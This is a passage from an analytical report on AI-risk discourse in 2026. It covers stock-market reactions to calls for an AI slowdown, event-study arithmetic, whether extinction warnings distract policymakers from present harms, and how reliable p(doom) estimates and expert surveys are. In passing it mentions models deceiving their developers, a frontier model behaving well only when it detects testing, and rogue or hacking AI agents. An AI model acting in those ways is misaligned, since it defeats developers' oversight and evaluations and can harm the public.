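| What changes | Chips for training | Chips for running existing models | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stop training more capable models | Most orders stop | Little change at first | Chip makers and data-centre builders |
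| Companies train more slowly | Orders shrink or arrive later | Little change | The same companies, but they lose less |
| Customers use existing models less | Orders probably shrink | Orders shrink | Chip makers and the companies that sell AI services |

The pattern of prices suggests that investors expected companies to build less while customers kept using what already existed. If they had expected customers to use AI less, they would probably have sold Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell AI services. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies would "stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could continue to grow while their spending fell, which would hurt Nvidia because its revenue comes from that spending.

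Dan Ives, another technology analyst, gave a different reason for Meta's shares to rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. An investor could buy Meta for either reason, but Ives's argument assumes that only the leaders slow down, while Luria's works best if everyone does.

Shares in software companies such as Adobe and Workday also rose. Investors had been selling these shares for fear that AI would take the companies' customers, and slower progress would give the companies more time. Shares in three cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta, gained between 12% and 14%, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Their investors may have responded more to Amodei's warning about AI agents attacking the internet than to his proposal to slow down.

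A share price combines how bad investors think an outcome would be with how likely they think it is, so it can't show exactly what they fear. Suppose a chip company's share would be worth $200 if spending continued as planned and $140 after a moderate slowdown. Investors who thought there was a 10% chance of a slowdown would pay $194. If they raised their estimate to 20%, they would pay $188, about 3% less. But the price would also fall from $194 to $188 if they feared a complete halt that would leave the share worth $80, and raised their estimate of its likelihood from 5% to 10%. A minister who looked at Nvidia's 3.4% fall couldn't tell whether investors were a little more worried about a halt or much more worried about a slowdown.

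Many analysts expected no material slowdown, including Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who was quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. Analysts told the newspaper that even if companies paused development of new models, current ones would continue to serve customers. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS saw a considerable new risk for chip companies but did not expect a massive slowdown, because leading AI companies had only recently started large new infrastructure projects. Deutsche Bank thought firms were unlikely to slow down while their rivals continued. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training, and said that until they all did, "they're not actually slowing down".

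These analysts were forecasting what companies would do, and most weren't judging whether AI is dangerous. An investor could fully agree with Amodei's warning and still buy Nvidia stock because they assumed nobody would follow his advice.

Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Anthropic's results count against this, at least in its own case, because its revenue had reportedly passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter and it had made a profit for two quarters in a row.

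### How to measure the effect of a warning

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a price change came from a particular piece of news. They calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return they would have predicted from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 usually rises or falls by 2% when the market rises or falls by 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and it is usually so small that we can ignore it for a single day. Researchers estimate both from daily prices over several months before the event, so that the event itself doesn't distort them.

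On 14 September, Nvidia's return was −3.4% and the S&P 500's was −0.48%. If we assume a β of 2 for Nvidia, its predicted return was 2 × −0.48%, or −0.96%. Its abnormal return was therefore −3.4% + 0.96%, or about −2.4%. Nvidia's share price fell by about $7.40 that day, to $210.96, and by this estimate about $5.30 of the fall was abnormal. The choice of β makes little difference because the market barely moved. A β of 1.5 would give an abnormal return of −2.7%, and a β of 2.5 would give −2.2%.

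Researchers then check whether an abnormal return of this size is unusual for the share by comparing it with the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. On 22 October, for example, Nvidia fell 4.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, which gives an abnormal return of −2.0% with the same β. The Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026) attributed the fall in AI shares that day to borrowing costs and to share prices that may have risen too far. Nvidia's fall in September was therefore not much larger than a fall that could happen on a bad day without a new call for a slowdown.

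One serious problem with the calculation is that the warnings affected the market as well as Nvidia. Nvidia is the largest company in the S&P 500, and if it made up 8% of the index, its own fall would account for more than half of the index's fall. The calculation subtracts this as an ordinary market movement, which makes the warnings' effect on Nvidia look smaller than it was. The warnings also pushed software and cybersecurity shares up, which makes the effect look larger.

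Choosing a different index can make the problem worse. The chip index fell 5.9%, largely because of the warnings. Measured against that index with a β of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return was +2.5%. Nvidia did better than other chip companies, but this doesn't mean the warnings helped it. An index of companies unrelated to AI would be better, but the warnings can affect their shares too. Health-care shares rose that day, partly because investors selling AI shares wanted a safer place for their money.

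The other problem is that other news arrived at the same time. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, briefly reached 5% that Monday for the first time since 2023. Higher yields make data centres more expensive to finance, and they make shares less attractive because investors can earn more from safe bonds. Oil prices had also jumped after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline, and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributed the wider market's reaction mainly to oil. Intel had its own news too, because Apple had told developers they could drop support for Macs with Intel chips.

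Expensive oil and borrowing should hurt both chip and software companies, but on 14 September the chip index fell 5.9% while an index of software companies rose 3.3%. Bond yields also ended the day slightly below Friday's level. The calls for a slowdown explain the gap between chips and software much better than oil or interest rates do. This gap is better evidence that the warnings moved prices than Nvidia's abnormal return is, although some of the rise in software shares may have been a recovery from earlier losses.

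SoftBank's 10.7% loss on Monday is harder to attribute. In an interview that *Fortune* published on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, Altman said that it was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public and that it would not do so in 2026. SoftBank and OpenAI's other early investors had been hoping to get a lot of cash from the sale. Both the essay and the interview reached Tokyo before trading opened on Monday, so no one can tell from that day's prices how much of the loss each caused.

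Altman cited safety as the reason for the delay, so the postponement was a kind of warning. It was also more costly than signing a statement, since OpenAI would have to wait for the money. But bond yields were rising and AI shares had been unsteady for some time, so OpenAI may also have waited because it expected investors to offer a low price. The delay is therefore only moderate evidence that OpenAI's leaders were worried about safety.

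Researchers usually look at only a few days around an event, because the result depends heavily on when they stop. The Nasdaq was 3% above its pre-essay level on 21 September, which would suggest that the warnings were harmless, but almost 7% below that level on 16 November. By then, Alphabet had reported slower growth in its search business, Democrats had won the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang had resigned as the head of Nvidia. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/16/2026* (2026) links Nvidia's fall that day to Huang's resignation, not to Amodei's essay two months earlier.

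### Promises that pay for data centres

Public claims about AI probably affect investment more over years than in a day, because companies pay for data centres long before they know whether customers will use them. Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, forecast in 2026 that spending on AI would pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. Even Anthropic's revenue of $11.5 billion in a quarter is small by comparison. The spending makes financial sense only if AI companies earn much more in the future, and promises of general or superhuman AI give investors one reason to believe they will.

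Belsunces Gonçalves, who coined the term "deep hype" for promises too distant to check, argues that vagueness helps such promises attract money. If nobody has settled how a technology will earn a profit, investors with different hopes can all support it. One fund might invest in general AI expecting it to replace office workers, and another expecting it to discover drugs. A company that makes a vague promise can also recover more easily when a product fails. If it promised general intelligence and hospitals don't buy its software for reading X-rays, it can move on to another use, whereas a company that promised only that software has failed.

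Belsunces Gonçalves sees venture capital, which funds young companies that may never make a profit, as central to this process. Venture capitalists need a few of their investments to grow enormously, so they have good reason to prefer stories about transforming the world to stories about modest improvements. Warnings can also help them, because an investor who believes that someone will build dangerous AI can present funding a careful company as a duty to humanity. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this makes extreme financial risks look like ethical ones.

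The concept of deep hype is useful for explaining how companies raise money before they can prove anything, but it can't distinguish hype from a correct forecast. Suppose that in 2026 two companies each promise AI that will surpass humans at all intellectual work by 2040. Both promises concern the distant future, would transform civilisation if fulfilled, and attract investors who can't check them. If one company turns out to be right, its promise will still have met the definition of deep hype for 14 years. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls promises of general AI "inflated" and says it lacks technical feasibility, but these are claims about the technology, and how a promise attracts money isn't evidence for or against them.

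A better way to tell a sound forecast from hype is to ask the company for smaller predictions with earlier dates, such as which jobs its models will be able to do next year and how much customers will pay for them. If the company repeatedly gets these wrong, its forecasts for 2040 deserve less trust.

Even a correct forecast about technology can lead to a bad investment. AI could become superhuman on schedule while cheap Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, force American companies to cut their prices. Shareholders who paid for the data centres might then lose money. So a rise or fall in AI shares doesn't show whether predictions of superhuman AI were right.

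### Debt and the government's stake

In the autumn of 2026, investors grew more worried about how companies were paying for AI. CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out, and concern about its debt helped push its shares down 10.1% on 22 October. Meta announced a new class of shares to help pay for AI. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12%, their worst day on record, after it reported that it was using more cash and that its search business was growing more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026) describes growing worries that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres would not produce enough profit.

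Some of the money also returns to its source, when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In September, Anthropic was in talks for Nvidia to become a major investor in its share sale. If Anthropic spent that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would be paying for part of its own sales. Such deals make companies depend on each other's forecasts, because if a customer cuts its plans, the supplier's sales and the value of its investment both fall.

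Debt makes it harder for companies to revise their expectations. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, pointed out that if the AI race slowed, companies would still have to pay for their leases, loans and electricity contracts. A company that has promised ten years of payments for a data centre needs demand to last that long, so it has a reason to keep predicting rapid progress and to oppose anything that might slow it. This is a financial version of the pattern Van Lente found, in which promises turn into requirements. Amodei's call for a slowdown is slightly more credible because a slowdown would hurt companies with such commitments, possibly including his own.

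Governments also gain a stake in the forecasts. *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that AI spending was driving much of US economic growth. In September, Bank of America expected technology companies to supply half of the growth in the S&P 500's earnings over the following year, and many Americans' retirement savings depend on such shares. Losses at two chip companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, also pulled South Korea's main share index down 3.3% on 14 September. A government that slowed AI down could therefore reduce economic growth and voters' savings within months, while no one would see any disaster it prevented.

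That gives politicians a motive to believe reassurances, but it doesn't show that they act on it. President Trump's main public argument against a slowdown was competition with China. Voters' anger about data centres pushes governments towards a slowdown. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Nvidia was down 8.3% and AMD 15.9% in morning trading. The causes included expensive borrowing and fear that, after the Democrats' victories, governments might force companies to pause data centre construction.

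## Do warnings of extinction distract policymakers from present harms?

Legislators have a limited number of days for hearings, and they can't spend the same hour on human extinction and on wrongful arrests. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. To show that this makes policy worse, its proponents need four premises:

1. Policymakers have limited attention.
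2. Talk of existential risk takes up some of it.
3. Policymakers would otherwise have given that attention to present harms.
4. Policy suffers as a result.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers observed that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to.

The third premise is much less certain. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If warnings of extinction take up four of those days, six are left for present harms. But if the warnings persuade the committee to spend 16 days on AI, five of them on extinction, 11 are left for present harms, one more than before. The six extra days would come from the committee's other work, such as questioning the head of the postal service.

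The fourth premise depends on how large the existential risk is. Moving four days of hearings to that subject would improve policy if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but even one day would be too many if the chance is close to zero. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore disagreement about the size of the risk.

Whether a warning displaces other concerns is also separate from whether it persuades anyone to act or leads to suitable rules.

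### The case for the argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, Nature published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between countries, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objected that this picture lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". If she is right, who gets invited to hearings matters more than how many are held.

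Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that the journal had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. This is an objection to the fourth premise. A small chance of extinction could justify some neglect of other problems, but the reply doesn't show that those problems aren't being neglected.

Some proponents argue that the scale of extinction makes present harms seem unimportant. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes the psychological argument that privacy breaches and misinformation look trifling next to human annihilation. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, make a philosophical argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They object to expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a policy reduces the chance of extinction by one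 in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future, it saves 100 million, which outweighs the benefit of any policy against biased hiring. Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who reason this way can't treat present harms as comparably important, however serious those harms become.

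They add that they take long-term risks seriously. Their objection works well against people whose case rests on distant generations, but not against someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies over 800 million expected deaths among people already alive.

Other critics accuse AI companies of distracting people on purpose. Writers in Scientific American wrote that corporate laboratories produce reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes the harms that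 politicians were about to regulate seem small.

Kayser-Bril relies mainly on the order of events. Policy documents that the US government published in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

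A deliberate strategy could explain this sequence, but so could the arrival of ChatGPT followed by ordinary lobbying. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have proof of a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the message worked and kept using it. The final AI Act also still included rules on present harms, including requirements for systems that sort job applicants or assess people's credit.

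In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while "deprioritizing" dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which she said is "already used to kill people", a harm that is hard to dismiss as minor. In response to the Associated Press report, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither reply, as the Associated Press reported it, mentioned military use.

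The same report says that talk of unproven threats also distracts from uncontrolled hacking by AI agents. This example is less convincing, because the September warnings probably drew Congress's attention to the Hugging Face attack.

### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test of displacement comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. None of the 10,800 participants took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose ones that fit the results.

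Three groups of participants read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, one about its immediate dangers and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

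| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
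| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results marked † are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average.

The headlines made participants slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't reliably reduce their concern about present harms. The second study's drop of 0.42 in that concern is the only result that favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small rise that wasn't statistically significant, so the drop may well have been chance. But the studies differed. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas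 participants in the third study rated all the statements.

Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than any amount of biased hiring. Some may have been thinking of the impact on their own lives, or a ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference. The first study's question about capability was also ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes a forecast with a judgement about ability. They noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later studies.

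These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister can't spend the same £10 million on testing whether models help to make chemical weapons and on investigating biased benefit decisions. Participants also read five headlines once, while a senior official may hear warnings for months from people they respect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They see the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider the effects on political agendas, funding and expertise an open question.

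### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider institutions more directly. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral. They reconstruct the argument from critics' articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

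The first supposed effect of these warnings is more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise, and that it probably caused the alarm about extinction too. They add that new money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

Critics also claim that executives come to dominate policy discussions and use their position to argue for self-regulation. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this could distract from present harms, but they attribute the executives' influence to their companies' existing wealth and power. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, though they usually played down risks.

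The analysis is less persuasive on the third effect, that companies steer public debate towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024. This shows how a company reacts to a scandal, but it doesn't show what its lobbyists raise with ministers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that corporate talk of the future could cause some distraction if it was very abstract and explicitly played down current harms, but they think this strategy would be risky because frightened politicians might regulate the companies more heavily.

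Politicians have acted on the present harms of AI while also considering future ones, which counts against the critics' last claim, that warnings of extinction lead them to write laws about future AI instead of present AI. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as frontier models. Legislators did spend months on SB 1047, but they still had time to pass the deepfake bills.

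Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. They give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about discrimination might prioritise but someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. A particular programme can lose funding even while total attention to AI rises. Their conclusion that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported" is fair, since critics haven't shown much displacement, but no one has ruled it out.

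### Hearings, reports and money

The Senate held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio. If warnings of extinction distracted Congress from present harms, these hearings would be a likely place to see it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the testimony and found that it sidelined present harms. But Leach found industry witnesses promoting, and senators adopting, three ideas other than extinction: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

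Altman, for instance, told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but said that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Even Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, estimated that general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Promises may therefore have distracted these senators more than warnings did. But Leach was looking for assumptions that favour the industry and did not measure how much time each subject got. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns.

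State governments paid even less attention to existential risk. Of the 18 reports by state AI committees that Migineishvili and colleagues analysed, 61% mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. Only about one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 or later, so the committees could easily have heard the warnings.

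These reports also cast doubt on *Nature*'s claim that talk of extinction is what lets the industry dominate. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups, so industry can evidently supply most of the contributors without such talk.

The evidence on funding is harder to interpret. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people concerned about existential risk gained resources and access. To show that this displaced work on present harms, critics would also need to show that such work lost resources or access, and the few available figures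 don't show a loss. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years, compared with $1 million for three years in 2021. The foundation may have been planning that grant before the statement, and we can't know whether it would otherwise have given more.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not work on bias, is probably the closest thing to an example of extinction warnings displacing work on present harms. But the government excluded bias from the institute's work in 2025, when ministers were talking less about extinction than about security and growth, and British regulators could still investigate biased decisions.

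A proper test would compare the staff, hearing days and money governments devoted to present harms before and after May 2023, and estimate what they would have done without the warnings. Neither Swoboda and colleagues nor the critics they answer make this comparison. Shoker's complaint about military AI is just as hard to check, because much of the relevant spending and staffing is secret.

### Which messages make people act

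A warning that leaves other concerns intact may still fail to persuade anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times.

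Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it ranked fourth of the six themes.

This method only ranks messages against each other. A respondent who was persuaded by all 18 would still have had to reject one in every question, so a low score doesn't mean that warnings of extinction persuade nobody. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what campaigners could say. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the whole score for mental health. Although jobs came first, people in focus groups rarely connected their own job worries with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

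Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, and the study supports the strategy they recommend. But they and their co-authors believe extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. They propose starting with jobs and children because public pressure on these issues could lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and liability rules, which might later help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that campaigns could win only much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

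The results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi fairly well. People who read about extinction become a little more likely to believe that AI could cause it, but other worries give them stronger reasons to write to their representative. The letter that 107 members of Congress signed after the warnings of September 2026 suggests that legislators may react differently.

### Rules that fit one danger and miss another

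Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some rules. Whistleblower protections, for example, would help both an employee who discovers that a hiring tool is biased and one who discovers that a model has deceived its developers.

Many other rules address only one kind of danger. California's SB 53 covers only the largest models, so it doesn't apply to a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest the wrong person. An audit of hiring software for racial bias won't reveal whether a frontier model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Neither the law nor the audit would restrict how an army uses AI to choose targets.

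Warnings of extinction could therefore harm policy even if nobody became less worried about present harms. A legislature under pressure to "do something about AI" might pass a law on frontier models and consider the subject closed. Or it might pass a law on deepfakes and do nothing about frontier models. California has passed separate laws on both, but it has a full-time legislature. A state whose legislators meet for two or three months a year might have time for only one.

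## Can policymakers rely on the probabilities that experts give?

A legislature with time for only one AI law has to decide how much weight to give human extinction, and that depends partly on how likely extinction is. Researchers and executives often give their p(doom), an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

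An insurer bases a driver's 5% chance of crashing this year on counts of crashes among similar drivers. Nobody can count human extinctions, so a p(doom) of 5% only describes one person's confidence. That person thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 20.

These estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Bengio and 10–20% for Hinton, while LeCun has put the figure below 1%. The estimates also don't all refer to the same event. Some people give no date, and some include permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, so an extinction forecast also needs an explanation of how the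 survivors die.

Deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade", but the summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said "this decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complained that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, but also moved the deadline to 2030. Hinton more or less agreed with Shendruk about the data. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

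### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against using these estimates in policy. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and they think nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research.

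Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting past cases. This works well for car insurance, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't work out from any of these how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it.

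A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as asteroids get larger. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the risk depends on inventions and political decisions. Some people have built models anyway. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, well below the 7% to 35% range in the essay contest Bates was entering.

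Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Hadshar describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held in 2022. For months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars) and 89 subject experts tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

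Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose probabilities to trust for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, both would still have to forecast about 100 million events before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

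That number is so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, most of which aren't rare. If they predicted the same events, and the true probabilities were all between 0 and 1%, a rough calculation suggests that a little over 1,000 events would be enough. That is still far more AI disasters than anyone could score, and a forecast of extinction could never be scored if it came true, because no one would be alive to do it.

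Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. That may be fair in a debate over a ban, but a minister who wants to know the size of the risk needs to consider errors in both directions.

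### Judgements that governments can't avoid

Governments already act on judgements about events with few or no precedents. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, but governments spend heavily on deterrence and arms control because they believe one could happen. They also prepare for engineered pandemics, which have never happened, although natural ones give some evidence about how a disease would spread.

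Judgement can also be useful when experts disagree. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after one news outlet published an article arguing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. But the forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, and they found out within weeks how well they had done. The example shows that people can forecast some unusual events, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it does not show that anyone can forecast extinction.

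Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove the need for one. If a government decides not to restrict AI because the estimates are unreliable, it is still judging that the risk is too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They offer no past cases or theory to support this claim either, though they promise to argue for it in a later essay.

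Words can also hide larger disagreements than numbers do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist and took it as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

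### What surveys of experts find

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the most widely quoted surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked roughly half of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high estimates.

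Another group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. The narrower question should not have the higher median, because the broader one covers the same catastrophes and others. Mentioning loss of control may have raised the estimates by bringing a frightening example to mind. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was asked.

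Wording makes even more difference to forecasts of when AI will match people. In the next survey, from December 2024, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in 2023 at more than 69 years. A minister who saw only the 2042 date would think there was much less time to prepare than one who saw only the 2098 date.

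AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, so the respondents had answered long before that summer's rogue agents. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 figure, which sounds like a sharp rise in alarm. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

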